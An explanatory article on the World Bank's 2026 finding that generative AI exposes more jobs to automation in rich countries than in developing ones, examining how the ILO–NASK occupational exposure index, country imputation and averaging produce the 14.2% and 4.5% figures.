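# The World Bank's 2026 finding that generative AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than in developing ones

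## What the World Bank reported, and what "at risk" means

The World Bank (2026) announced on 4 August 2026 that generative AI, the kind of artificial intelligence that produces text, images or computer code on request, puts 14.2% of existing jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. The estimated shares of jobs in which AI could meaningfully raise productivity are much closer, at 18.7% in high-income countries and 16.2% in developing ones.

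The World Bank reported the finding when it released its *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The Bank lends to and advises the governments of developing countries, and its economists examine one large theme at length in this flagship report each year. Gaurav Nayyar directed the 2026 edition, subtitled "The Promise of Artificial Intelligence". Indermit Gill, the chief economist, oversaw the work and wrote the foreword.

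Nayyar's team argues that AI can supply expertise that developing countries are short of, such as medical diagnosis or advice to farmers, and that these countries can benefit without building advanced models. The World Bank advises most governments to adopt existing tools, focus mainly on adapting them to local languages and conditions, and leave frontier models to others for now. It also warns that shortages of electricity, internet access, skills and capable institutions could limit the gains. The jobs estimate supports the optimistic side of this case, because a poor country has less reason to keep the technology out if few jobs are at immediate risk. Gill writes in the foreword that developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear" than richer ones.

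### Tasks, occupations and exposure

The estimate starts from tasks, which are single pieces of work such as marking an essay. An occupation is the set of tasks that goes with a job title. A teacher, for example, plans lessons, delivers them, marks students' work and talks to parents. To compare countries, the researchers use a common list of occupations called ISCO-08, the 2008 version of the classification from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. Each digit added to an ISCO-08 code narrows the group. Code 4 covers clerical support workers, 41 general and keyboard clerks, 413 keyboard operators, and 4132 data entry clerks.

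Exposure is the degree to which generative AI could technically do an occupation's tasks. Researchers score the tasks and sort occupations by the result. The World Bank counts jobs as at risk of automation when nearly all their tasks are highly exposed, because AI could then replace much of the work. When AI could do some of the tasks and the worker would still do others, the Bank counts the jobs as ones AI could make more productive, an effect economists call augmentation.

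The World Bank report's glossary defines automation as the use of AI to perform tasks that people used to perform, and augmentation as its use to complement people in tasks they still perform and oversee. The four headline numbers sort jobs by which of the two is more likely if AI comes into the workplace, and do not measure actual use. It would therefore be more exact to call the two shares automation exposure and augmentation exposure.

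Displacement is a loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work. Jobs can be exposed to automation for years without any displacement. In their chapter on jobs, Nayyar's team describes several opposing effects when a firm adopts AI. Workers finish tasks faster, so the firm may need fewer of them. But its costs also fall, and if it sells more at a lower price, it may need more labour. New tasks also appear that need workers. The net effect on employment depends on all of these changes, and exposure scores don't measure it.

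The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by gross national income per person and updates the thresholds every July. The team says its chart of exposure uses the thresholds for the Bank's fiscal year 2025. Under those, low-income countries had incomes of up to $1,145 per person, lower-middle-income countries up to $4,515, and upper-middle-income countries up to $14,005. Countries above that were high-income. "Developing countries" means the first three groups together, so the 4.5% figure covers economies as different as China and Ethiopia.

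### What the four numbers imply

No job falls into both classes, so the shares can be added as well as divided.

| Share of existing jobs | High-income countries | Developing countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation exposure | 14.2% | 4.5% | 3.2 |
| Augmentation exposure | 18.7% | 16.2% | 1.15 |
| Total exposure | 32.9% | 20.7% | 1.6 |

About a third of jobs in rich countries have some meaningful exposure to generative AI, compared with about a fifth in developing countries. Jobs that AI could largely take over account for 9.7 percentage points of the 12.2-point gap. They make up 43% of exposed jobs in high-income countries and 22% in developing countries. Jobs that AI could assist are nearly as common in developing countries as in rich ones, so the main question is why jobs it could largely take over are so much rarer there.

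A given job is more likely to have automation exposure in a rich country, but developing countries probably have more such jobs in total because they have more people. More than 80% of the world's population lives in developing countries, or at least four people for every one in a rich country. If about the same fraction of people work in both places, and the shares of 14.2% and 4.5% hold for each group's workforce as a whole, then developing countries have at least 18 jobs with automation exposure (4 × 4.5) for every 14.2 in rich countries. This estimate is rough, but the direction is fairly safe, since the population ratio only has to exceed 3.2.

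### Where the numbers come from

The press release draws on the report's overview, where Nayyar's team uses a milder phrase than "at risk". They describe about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries as "amenable to automation by generative AI", compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The same sentence gives the 16.2% figure for augmentation in low- and middle-income countries but omits the matching figure for high-income countries, which the press release includes.

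A chart beside that sentence divides employment in each of the four income groups into high, medium, and no or low exposure. It covers 137 countries, 47 of them high-income. The team explains in a note below the chart that high exposure "will more likely lead to AI automating jobs" and that medium exposure will more likely lead to AI complementing them. According to an endnote, an occupation counts as exposed if it falls into one of four classes, called gradients, in an index that the ILO built with NASK, a Polish research institute. About a quarter of the occupations in ISCO-08 count as exposed.

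The chart appears again in the chapter on jobs, where the data notes let readers trace the figures to their source. Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*, list the origin of the data behind each exhibit. For the exposure chart, they used a file that three economists, Paweł Gmyrek, Mariana Viollaz and Hernan Winkler, had sent them directly. The same three supplied the data for a chart in the first chapter that plots how analytical and how manual the work in each occupation is, and marks which occupations are exposed. That chart is relevant to why the gap exists, but it contains none of the four headline shares, so it is not a second source for them.

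The estimate thus comes from the background paper by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), *Disruption without Dividend*, which the ILO and the World Bank each published in their own working paper series. In the abstract, Gmyrek and colleagues report that developing economies are less exposed to automation overall than advanced economies but have comparable potential for augmentation. They attribute this to differences in occupational structure, meaning how a country's employment is divided among occupations.

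The sources differ in some details. Gmyrek and colleagues cover 135 countries, two fewer than the report's chart. The chart's note lists income groups from fiscal year 2025, whereas Nayyar and colleagues list the July 2026 classification for the version in the jobs chapter. Neither difference seems likely to matter much to a threefold gap.

In the foreword, Gill writes that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies, "compared with more than a third in high-income economies". The first figure is consistent with the 4.5%, but the second is more than twice the 14.2% in the overview. It is close to the 32.9% given for total exposure in rich countries, so the foreword probably compares automation exposure in developing economies with total exposure in high-income ones. The overview and the press release agree with each other, so their figures are the better ones to use.

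Outsiders can check only part of this, because the licence on the exposure data does not allow redistribution and the World Bank left those files out of the package for the report. Ayala (2026) had already reviewed the background paper, *Disruption Without Dividend*, for the World Bank in January 2026, running the code on a new computer and reproducing every exhibit accurately. This is good evidence that the published numbers follow from the data and the code, but it does not show whether the scores correctly describe what AI can do in a given occupation.

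### From "amenable" to "under threat"

The wording of the finding grew stronger with repetition, starting with the World Bank's own press release, which changed "amenable to automation" to "at risk of automation". The original phrase describes a technical property of the work, while the new one suggests a danger to whoever does it.

TechCentral.ie's *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (2026), published a day later, describes workers in wealthy countries as "much more vulnerable to job losses" and puts 14.2% of jobs there "under threat". It also calls the 18.7% a forecast. By this point an estimate of what AI could technically do had become a prediction about employment. The change is easy to miss because all the numbers in the article are correct.

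Other coverage had a different emphasis. *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026) led with the opportunity for poorer countries and the short time they have to take it. Four months earlier, when the background paper was new, Campus Technology ran the headline *AI Will Reshape Work More than Replace It* (2026). That is a fair reading of the same data, since augmentation exposure exceeds automation exposure in both groups of countries.

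A headline about wealthy countries leaves out a risk to developing ones. When the ILO presented the background paper, it warned that disruption in developing economies may arrive faster than productivity gains, partly because many workers whom AI could help lack the internet access to use it. This can be true even if a smaller share of jobs in those economies is exposed to automation.

### What the percentage counts

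The 14.2% is the share of existing jobs that are in occupations where generative AI could technically do much of the work. It has no timeline. In the press release, "more than three times as likely to be at risk" refers to the chance that a job picked at random is exposed, not to each worker's chance of losing a job, though the phrase is easy to read that way. Under this method, a data entry clerk's job is exposed to automation and a bricklayer's is not, so the percentage depends on how many people do each kind of work.

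Automation exposure also leaves out cost. Firms automate a task when the machine is cheaper than the worker, and where wages are low it often isn't. The World Bank gives the example of shops where cameras and software replace the checkout. Several rich countries have them, but developing countries rarely do, because cashiers there earn far less than the equipment costs. These shops use computer vision rather than generative AI, but the same reasoning applies. Two countries with the same automation exposure could therefore see quite different amounts of automation.

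Nayyar's team lists further limits in a box on exposure measures, some of which could make the estimates too high and others too low. Exposure ignores whatever stops firms from adopting AI, so anyone who reads it as a forecast of the next few years will probably expect too much displacement. The scores also rest on fixed descriptions of present-day tasks. More occupations could become exposed as AI improves, so today's percentages may be too low. The scores leave out new tasks and occupations that AI creates. They also depend on people's judgements of whether AI can do a task, which contain errors that could make the scores too high or too low.

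Similar cautions apply to the more hopeful pair of numbers. The 16.2% is the share of jobs in which AI could help, whether or not the people in them have access to it. The team notes that this figure might understate the potential because it leaves out new tasks that AI could perform. About two thirds of jobs in rich countries and four fifths in developing ones have little or no exposure, but their low scores relate only to generative AI, so these jobs could still be lost to robots or a recession.

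The chapter on jobs opens with Perlah, who works in the Philippines answering calls from an American bank's customers. An AI tool listens to her conversations and suggests replies, some useful and some wrong, and she wonders how long she will keep her job. Gill lists call-centre work among the kinds of work that AI threatens. For now, Perlah's employer uses the technology to assist her, but her occupation's exposure score would be the same if the employer had used it to replace her.

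## How an occupation gets its exposure score

Perlah, the call-centre worker in the Philippines, would probably appear in international statistics as a contact centre information clerk, code 4222 in ISCO-08. That occupation has an exposure score of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts it in gradient 3 and therefore on the automation side of the World Bank's figures. The score comes from the ILO–NASK index, published in May 2025 in the working paper *Generative AI and Jobs*. Gmyrek helped build the index before he worked on the background paper.

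### From Polish job descriptions to a global index

Most researchers who score occupations for AI exposure start from O*NET, an American database of what each job involves. The ILO–NASK team started from Poland's national classification of occupations, which lists 29,753 tasks under 2,541 job titles. Troszyński, Berg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* how they turned this list into a worldwide index.

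The scoring began with a survey of 1,640 working people from all the major occupational groups. Each person rated how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own group, from 0 for no potential to 100 for full potential. (The published scores use a scale of 0 to 1.) Together, the respondents rated 2,861 tasks, just under a tenth of the Polish list. At least 20 people rated each task, so the average respondent must have rated 35 or more.

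The researchers then grouped the rated tasks by meaning and had a panel of Polish and international experts check the workers' ratings for 608 of them. NASK's *How will generative AI affect the labour market?* mentions several rounds of Delphi-style discussion, in which experts give their judgements, learn how the others answered and then reconsider. The team corrected the 608 scores using the survey and the experts' revisions, and adjusted the remaining 2,253 automatically to match.

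The team gave these 2,861 corrected scores to an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4, as examples and had it predict scores for the 3,266 tasks that ISCO-08 lists under its occupations. They compared the predictions with the ILO's 2023 index, reviewed the tasks with the largest differences by hand, and corrected some of the scores. They then used the model to score all 29,753 Polish tasks, which gave them a separate and more detailed index for Poland.

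The international figures use the ISCO-08 scores, which cover 3,266 tasks, or fewer than eight per occupation on average. The nearly 30,000 tasks that Gmyrek and colleagues cite in the background paper are the total for the whole project. The survey respondents rated Polish tasks rather than ISCO-08 tasks, so a model estimated what the workers and experts would have said about each ISCO-08 task. Some of these estimates were then corrected manually.

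As a check, the team calculated each occupation's average score from the Polish tasks and again from the ISCO-08 tasks, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets. Troszyński and colleagues take this as confirmation that the method is highly reliable. The correlation suggests that the results depend little on which task list is used. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the same procedure produced both sets from largely the same examples.

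A different AI model might also have given different scores. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) tested this for Britain by building an exposure index nine times, each with a different rater. The two upper skill groups of occupations scored 37 percentile points above the two lower ones, and the gap was at least 31 points with every rater. The two upper groups differed by only four points, and their order was reversed with two of the nine raters. The choice of model is therefore unlikely to change the contrast between a clerk and a bricklayer, but it could easily change the order of two office jobs with similar scores.

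### The average and the spread

Two numbers summarise the task scores of an occupation. The mean, μ, is the ordinary average. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far the individual tasks lie from that average. For an occupation with n tasks scored x₁ to xₙ:

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

σ = √[((x₁ − μ)² + (x₂ − μ)² + … + (xₙ − μ)²) / n]

If every task has the same score, σ is zero. It grows as some tasks become much more exposed than others.

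Using the rules below, the team puts each occupation in the highest class whose conditions it meets. The index covers 427 of the 436 occupations in ISCO-08. The others, such as the armed forces, have no task descriptions to score.

| Class | Condition | Number of occupations | Examples, with mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 | 13 | Data entry clerks (0.70), payroll clerks (0.61) |
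| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | 38 | Translators (0.59), accountants (0.51) |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | 44 | Systems analysts (0.49), shopkeepers (0.43) |
| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | 17 | Cashiers (0.39), car, taxi and van drivers (0.28) |
| Minimal exposure | μ < 0.5 and μ + σ > 0.4 | 84 | |
| Not exposed | none of the above | 231 | Bricklayers (0.09) |

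The sum μ + σ roughly indicates how exposed an occupation's more exposed tasks are, and μ − σ does the same for its less exposed tasks. Gradient 4 requires μ − σ to reach 0.5, while gradients 1 and 2 require only that μ + σ reach it.

Two invented occupations show the effect. The first has four tasks that all score 0.45. Its mean (μ) is 0.45 and its standard deviation (σ) is zero, so μ + σ is 0.45 and the occupation has only minimal exposure. The second has tasks that score 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20. Its mean is also 0.45, but σ is 0.21, so μ + σ is 0.66, which is enough for gradient 2. The second occupation counts as exposed because it includes tasks that AI could largely do.

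Gmyrek and colleagues see gradient 4 as close to the traditional idea of automation risk and gradient 3 as significant exposure with growing automation risk. They see gradients 1 and 2 as leaning towards augmentation. On this reading, 51 occupations are exposed to automation and 61 to augmentation.

### An invoice clerk, a public relations officer and a roofer

Troszyński and colleagues print the task scores for a few occupations from the Polish index, so readers can redo the calculation. The Polish classification lists seven tasks for an invoice clerk. Issuing sales invoices scores 0.75, keeping the register of customers and suppliers 0.72, and checking and accepting correction notes 0.65. A roofer has fifteen tasks. Studying the drawings and working out the materials and tools needed scores highest, at 0.35, while laying tiles scores 0.08.

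Public relations professionals fall in the middle. The ISCO-08 index gives them a mean score (μ) of 0.43 and places them in gradient 2. That gradient requires μ + σ to reach 0.5, so the spread of their scores (σ) must be at least about 0.07.

| Occupation | Task scores | μ | σ | Test | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerk | 0.75, 0.72, three at 0.68, two at 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.03 | μ − σ = 0.65 | Gradient 4 |
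| Public relations professional | | 0.43 | 0.07 or more | μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Gradient 2 |
| Roofer | 0.35, two at 0.25, 0.15, 0.12, seven at 0.10, three at 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.08 | μ + σ = 0.22 | Not exposed |

The contrast between the clerk and the roofer is plausible, and almost any method would show it, but some of the task scores are less convincing. Organising the workstation in line with health and safety, fire and ergonomic rules, one of the invoice clerk's tasks, scores 0.65. The roofer's nearest equivalent, organising the work site and the routes for moving materials, scores 0.25. The two tasks aren't identical, but it is hard to see why generative AI would be so much better at the clerk's. Perhaps the model's predictions for a task are influenced by the rest of the job. If so, the scores would make clerical occupations look more uniform than they are.

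A single task can change the spread (σ) much more than the mean (μ). If the clerk's workstation task scored 0.25, the mean would fall to 0.63, but σ would rise from 0.03 to 0.16. That would lower μ − σ to 0.47 and take the occupation out of gradient 4. It would then fit none of the published definitions exactly, because gradient 3 requires a mean below 0.6. The team seems to put such cases in gradient 3 anyway, since the Polish list includes several occupations there with a mean of 0.61. The invoice clerk would still have automation exposure.

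### From spread to augmentation

The 1,640 workers answered a survey question about automation only, not about whether AI would make them better at a task or do it for them. The division into automation and augmentation is therefore an inference from the pattern of scores.

The inference has a reasonable basis in how firms organise work. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) compare automatic telephone switching with a tool that files expense reports for academic economists. Automatic switching did nearly everything that telephone operators did, and demand for operators fell sharply. The expense tool does only a small part of the economists' job, so they spend the time they save on research or teaching. Because each economist gets more done, universities may even want more of them. When only some of an occupation's tasks score highly, workers can likewise concentrate on the others, but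 when all of them do, workers are in a similar position to the telephone operators and have no other tasks to move their time to.

Gmyrek and colleagues cite evidence for this from real firms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied how demand for labour within firms changes with the exposure of workers' tasks to AI. Demand for an occupation fell as the average exposure of its tasks rose. For the same average exposure, demand was higher when exposure varied more across tasks, because workers shifted their effort to what AI could not do. To test whether AI caused these changes, they used differences in AI adoption that came from firms' historical patterns of hiring from universities, not from current demand for labour.

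The study supports looking at both numbers and is the best evidence for the index's design. But Hampole and colleagues measured exposure to AI and machine learning from 2010 to 2023, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so most of what they observed was older software that predicts and classifies. Workers may well reallocate their time in a similar way with generative AI, but the data provide little direct evidence of this. They also found only modest effects on total employment, because firms that adopted AI became more productive and hired more workers, which offset the lower demand for exposed occupations.

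Another difficulty is that the boundary between automation and augmentation, which lies between gradients 3 and 2, depends only on whether an occupation's mean is above or below 0.5. Gradient 3 also requires μ + σ to be at least 0.5, but any occupation with a mean of at least 0.5 already meets that condition. The spread (σ) only decides whether an occupation with a lower mean counts as exposed, and whether one with a high mean belongs in gradient 4 or gradient 3.

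Hampole and colleagues' result would imply a different boundary. If demand falls with the mean (μ) and rises with the spread (σ), the change in demand is roughly −aμ + bσ, where a and b are positive. A wider spread can then offset a higher mean, so the dividing line should slope, whereas the index fixes it at a mean of 0.5. Under the index's rules, an occupation with a mean of 0.52 and a spread of 0.25 falls in gradient 3, as automation, while one with a mean of 0.48 and a spread of 0.03 falls in gradient 2, as augmentation. The theory could easily reverse these classifications.

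The World Bank describes automation exposure as nearly all of a job's tasks being highly exposed. This fits gradient 4 well but gradient 3 poorly, because the mean score in gradient 3 can be as low as 0.5, and Troszyński and colleagues label that class "significant exposure, high task variability". In Poland, gradient 3 accounts for 8.58% of employment and gradient 4 for 4.89%, so nearly two thirds of the jobs with automation exposure are in gradient 3.

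The augmentation label also has problems. Gradient 1 includes shop assistants, market stallholders, package deliverers and taxi drivers. Drivers have a mean of 0.28, so their spread must be at least about 0.22 for them to qualify, which means that AI could do a few of their tasks but little of the rest. It is reasonable to conclude that AI won't replace these workers by doing those few tasks, but a high spread doesn't show whether it would make them noticeably more productive.

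Polish workers seem unsure as well. In a December 2024 survey, Troszyński and colleagues asked them how the spread of generative AI was affecting their position at work. The effect was called negative by 14% of workers in occupations that are not exposed, 16% in those with minimal exposure, 24% in gradients 1 and 2 together, and 29% in gradients 3 and 4. These opinions are poor evidence of what AI will do, but if workers in gradients 1 and 2 saw it mainly as help, their answers would probably differ more from those of the most exposed group.

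The two labels are probably broadly right. Occupations in gradients 1 and 2 have lower mean scores, and Hampole and colleagues found that a lower mean goes with a smaller loss of demand. But the case for calling gradient 4 "automation" is much stronger than the case for calling gradient 3 that, and "less likely to be replaced" would be a safer description of gradients 1 and 2 than "likely to become more productive".

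### Whose judgement the scores record

Gmyrek and colleagues describe the scores as the "perceived technical feasibility" of automating tasks, but many of the workers who judged the tasks may have known little about the technology. In the December 2024 survey, which used a different sample of the same workforce, 19.4% of Polish workers could name a generative AI tool without prompting, and 65.8% recognised at least one on a list. The expert panel was meant to correct for this, but the experts saw only 608 of the tasks.

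Another way to score exposure is to look at what people use AI for. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares this approach with feasibility scoring and adjusts its task scores using records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. These records show real behaviour, but they miss some AI use because people may do a task with another model or with specialised software at work. Feasibility scores are more complete, but they include uses that may never become practical.

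The index also gives every task the same weight. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), which uses the same score file, confirms that an occupation's score is the mean of its task scores. In the clerk's score, arranging the workstation therefore counts as much as issuing invoices, even if it takes much less time. *Who Counts as Exposed?* weights tasks by the share of working time people report spending on them, which is more realistic but requires data that most countries lack.

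The tasks behind the global scores come from ISCO-08, and only the examples that guided the model came from Poland, so the objection that the material is Polish is partly mistaken. The resulting ranking is also close to those built from American data. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of Indian graduates, reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.83. A more serious limitation is that any fixed list gives each occupation the same tasks in every country, even where workers do different ones.

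Fixed task lists can also be out of date. The ISCO-08 descriptions date from 2008. Gmyrek and colleagues prefer the Polish classification to static job descriptions partly because the Polish administration updates it regularly. Yet its entry for a proofreader includes checking lines of text set by linotype, a hot-metal typesetting machine that printers abandoned decades ago. The task scores 0.68 for automation by generative AI. It hardly changes the proofreader's average of 0.69, but it shows that work almost nobody does any more can still get a precise-looking score.

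### Occupations close to the line

Exposure is continuous, but the classes divide it into categories. No occupation scores above 0.70. An average of 0.5 is halfway between no potential and full potential on the scale the workers used, and passing it does not mark any particular change in a job.

Many occupations lie close to the cutoff between automation and augmentation. Accountants have a mean score of 0.51, which counts as automation exposure, while accounting associate professionals, who do the more routine part of the same work, have 0.49, which counts as augmentation. Software developers (0.53) and systems analysts (0.49) also fall on opposite sides. Because the scores come from a few dozen opinions per task, expert corrections and then a model's predictions, differences of two or four hundredths mean little.

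Graphic designers show how much can depend on the task list. Their ISCO-08 occupation, graphic and multimedia designers, has a mean score of 0.49, which puts it in gradient 2. The Polish classification splits the same occupation into narrower job titles. Graphic designers score 0.58 there, multimedia computer artists 0.60, multimedia animation specialists 0.61 and web page designers 0.64, all in gradient 3 or 4. The two versions of the index have an overall correlation of 0.92, which suggests the general ranking is reliable, but an occupation like this can still fall in a different gradient.

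Based on the published mean scores, which Troszyński and colleagues round to two decimal places, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.48 would increase the number of occupations with automation exposure from 51 to 61. Raising it to 0.52 would reduce the number to 45. Neither change would affect data entry clerks, at the high end of the scale, or bricklayers, at the low end. The number of jobs reclassified in each country would depend on how many people work there in borderline occupations such as accountant, systems analyst or graphic designer.

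## How occupation scores become figures for countries

An accountant has the same exposure score in France and in Mali. Under this method, countries differ only in how many people do each kind of work. Gmyrek and colleagues calculate a country's automation exposure, A, as a sum over its occupations:

A = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

In each term, s is the occupation's share of the country's employment, and g is the share of that occupation in gradients 3 and 4. When the data list every detailed ISCO-08 occupation separately, g is either 1, as for data entry clerks, or 0, as for bricklayers, because each occupation has a single class in the index. The same sum with gradients 1 and 2 gives augmentation exposure.

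In a hypothetical country where 3% of workers are accountants, 1% are data entry clerks, 6% are shopkeepers and 90% are bricklayers, automation exposure is 4% (the accountants and clerks) and augmentation exposure is 6% (the shopkeepers). Jobs above the threshold count equally however far above it they score, so an accountant's job, with a score of 0.51, adds as much to the total as a data entry clerk's, with 0.70.

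### Detailed surveys and coarser tables

The calculation requires the number of people working in each 4-digit occupation, which many countries don't publish. Gmyrek and colleagues use four collections of surveys that ask people about their jobs. LABLAC covers Latin America, a household survey covers the West African Economic and Monetary Union, and the World Bank's Global Labor Database covers developing countries in several regions. For rich countries, the team mostly uses the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), an OECD test of adults' reading, arithmetic and problem-solving.

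For the remaining countries, the team uses tables from ILOSTAT, the ILO's statistics database, which divide employment into 2-digit occupation groups. These groups are often too coarse for the index. Group 24, business and administration professionals, for example, includes both accountants, who count towards automation exposure, and public relations professionals, who count towards augmentation exposure.

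The team says it has 4-digit data for 50 countries, but an appendix table suggests a smaller number. The table lists 49 surveys that the team used for a related analysis of internet access, most of them from the same collections, and only 26 have 4-digit codes. India's survey has 3-digit codes and Brazil's has 2-digit codes. The US and UK surveys have only 1-digit codes, which separate managers from clerks but not one kind of clerk from another. For most countries, then, the published figure combines the country's own employment data with occupational detail from elsewhere.

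The surveys also differ in size. Mexico's has 782,654 observations, France's 4,377 and Belgium's 2,670. In a simple random sample of 3,000 workers, an automation exposure of 14% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way, which is small compared with the 9.7-point gap between rich and developing countries. Small samples matter more when the team describes a single occupational group, because a survey of 3,000 people has only about 70 in the average 2-digit group.

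Most of the surveys date from 2021 to 2024, so the "existing jobs" in the World Bank's August 2026 announcement are jobs that existed a few years earlier, in some countries before ChatGPT appeared.

### Borrowing detail from a similar country

When a country lacks 4-digit codes, Gmyrek and colleagues take the missing detail from a "donor", a similar country that has them. They choose the donor with a method called k-nearest neighbours, which picks the closest country based on the shares of employment in each 1-digit occupational group, the share of people who use the internet, the World Bank region, and the logarithms of income per person and population.

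These characteristics have different units, so the team first standardises them. It subtracts the average for all countries from each value and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (x − average) / standard deviation

In the usual version of the method, the distance between countries a and b is then:

d = √[(z₁ₐ − z₁ᵦ)² + (z₂ₐ − z₂ᵦ)² + …]

The k in the name is the number of neighbours. In the instructions for their code, Gmyrek and colleagues describe taking exposure from the "closest match", so k is 1 and each country has a single donor. For every 2-digit group, the code calculates the share of the donor's workers who are in each gradient, then multiplies it by the group's weight in the other country's employment. In the formula, s comes from the country and g from the donor, and g can now be any fraction between 0 and 1.

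Suppose business and administration professionals make up 5% of employment in a country without detailed codes, and 60% of them have automation exposure in its donor but only 30% do in the country itself. The method would add 3 percentage points to the country's automation exposure for this group (5% × 0.6) when it should add 1.5 (5% × 0.3). That 1.5-point error would be a third of the 4.5% average for developing countries, but only about a tenth of the 14.2% for rich ones.

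This could affect India's figures. Systems analysts and software developers fall on opposite sides of the automation cutoff but share the 3-digit group 251. India's survey can't separate them, so the split has to come from a donor country. India has an unusually large software export industry, and no other country at its income level is likely to have quite the same mix of computing jobs.

The choice of donor is also open to question. Standardising gives each numerical characteristic about the same influence, so a country's population counts about as much as its share of clerks. But a country's size seems unlikely to affect whether its office professionals are accountants or publicists. There are also few rich donors. Of the 26 countries with 4-digit codes in the appendix table, the paper classes only eight as high-income: Belgium, Chile, Czechia, France, Poland, Slovakia, Spain and Uruguay.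 Several large economies may well share a donor, in which case their errors would not cancel out in the average.

However, the donor matters only in groups that mix exposed and unexposed occupations. Farm workers and builders, who make up a large part of the workforce in poor countries, have no automation exposure in any donor. The contrast between a mainly agricultural economy and one with many office jobs comes from each country's own employment data. Borrowed detail could therefore shift a country's figure by a point or two, but it is unlikely to have produced a threefold gap.

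The team could easily test how large the errors are by hiding Mexico's detailed codes, estimating its exposure from a donor and comparing the result with the true figure. Gmyrek and colleagues report that their separate model of internet access is right 83% of the time, but they don't report how accurate the estimates from donors are.

### Which workers are missing

The final sample has 135 countries according to the text of the paper, though the appendix names 137, the same number as in the World Bank's chart. Together they account for 67% of world employment. Gmyrek and colleagues report very uneven coverage across income groups:

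| Income group | Share of the group's employment in the sample |
|---|---|
| High-income | 75.8% |
| Upper-middle-income | 31.5% |
| Lower-middle-income | 99.2% |
| Low-income | 81.6% |

The figure in the second row is low mainly because the sample doesn't include China, which has more workers than any other upper-middle-income country. Malaysia and Turkey are also missing, as are three rich countries, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The sample covers 30% of employment in East Asia and the Pacific, compared with 99% in South Asia.

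About 650 million people work in high-income countries and 2.9 billion in developing ones. At the coverage rates above, the sample includes about 490 million of the first group and 1.9 billion of the second. It leaves out about a third of workers in developing countries, most of them in the richest of the three groups of developing countries.

This probably makes the 4.5% too low for all jobs in developing countries. In the paper's smaller sample of 49 countries, about 10% of women and 6% of men in upper-middle-income countries, or roughly 8% of workers, are exposed to automation, compared with under 3% of workers in low-income countries. Gmyrek and colleagues also quote the ILO's global model, in which total exposure is 25% in upper-middle-income countries, 20% in lower-middle-income countries and 11% in low-income countries.

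If 4.5% is right for the jobs in the sample and 8% is right for the missing third, the figure for all developing countries would be about 5.7%. Rich countries would then have two and a half times the automation exposure of developing ones, instead of more than three times. This estimate is rough because it assumes that China resembles countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Thailand, when it might have a smaller or larger share of clerks and accountants. But leaving China out would make the published figure too high only if China's automation exposure were below 4.5%, which seems unlikely for a country at its income level.

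The averages also depend on how countries are grouped. The paper's appendix lists 42 countries as high-income, whereas the World Bank's chart has 47. The paper counts Russia, Bulgaria and Costa Rica as upper-middle-income, but all three have since become high-income. Such moves can lower both averages. If a country with an automation exposure of 9% moves up, developing countries lose a member that was above their average and rich countries gain one that is below theirs. Reclassification could therefore account for part of any future change in the two averages.

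### Weighting by country or by job

The World Bank then averages the country figures within each income group. It could weight each country by its number of workers, so that India counts for far more than Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people that is also in the sample, or it could weight all countries equally. Only the first method produces a share of all jobs, which is how most readers will understand "4.5% of existing jobs".

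The chart's notes don't make clear which method the World Bank used. They refer to "the average score for exposure to generative AI across 137 countries", and the axis shows the share of total employment, but neither mentions weights. In the same chapter, the notes to charts about firms state that each country has equal weight.

The global figures in the background paper offer a hint. Gmyrek and colleagues report that about 17% of employment worldwide has augmentation exposure and roughly 8% has automation exposure. The headline percentages can be combined in both ways to see which comes closer:

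| Method | Augmentation exposure | Automation exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, 47 rich and 90 developing countries | 17.1% | 7.8% |
| Equal weight, 42 rich and 95 developing countries | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Weight by jobs in the sample | 16.7% | 6.5% |
| Global figures in the paper | about 17% | roughly 8% |

The augmentation figures can't be used to tell the three methods apart, because all three round to 17%. For automation, equal weights fit better. Weighting by jobs would give 8% only if high-income countries had about 36% of the jobs in the sample, and they have about 21%.

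The data files also suggest equal weighting. For the exposure chart, Nayyar and colleagues list a file of scores by country, which is all a simple average would need. For a different chart, which projects exposure to 2035, they list a separate file with the number of workers in each occupation. But the file of country scores may also contain employment totals, and the paper's global figures are rounded and could be based on a slightly different set of countries, so the evidence makes equal weighting more likely but doesn't establish it.

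The effect of leaving out China depends on how the averages weight countries. If they weight countries by employment, adding China could raise the figure for developing countries by about a percentage point. If every country counts equally, China would be one more among 90, and an exposure of 8% would raise the average by only 0.04 points. The published 4.5% would then be a nearly complete average of countries, but a poor guide to the share of jobs exposed across the developing world.

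### What the World Bank's reviewers checked

Ayala used the code from Gmyrek and colleagues to reproduce exhibits including the country exposure charts, the country list and the coverage table. The researchers gave the reviewers the restricted survey data directly. The code took about an hour and a quarter to run and produced identical results when the reviewers ran it twice in a row.

The review did not test whether the donors are good substitutes. It also did not cover the two headline averages, which Gmyrek and colleagues do not give in the text of their paper. Nayyar's team received the country figures for its chart in April 2026, three months after the review. Another World Bank team later checked the code for the whole report.

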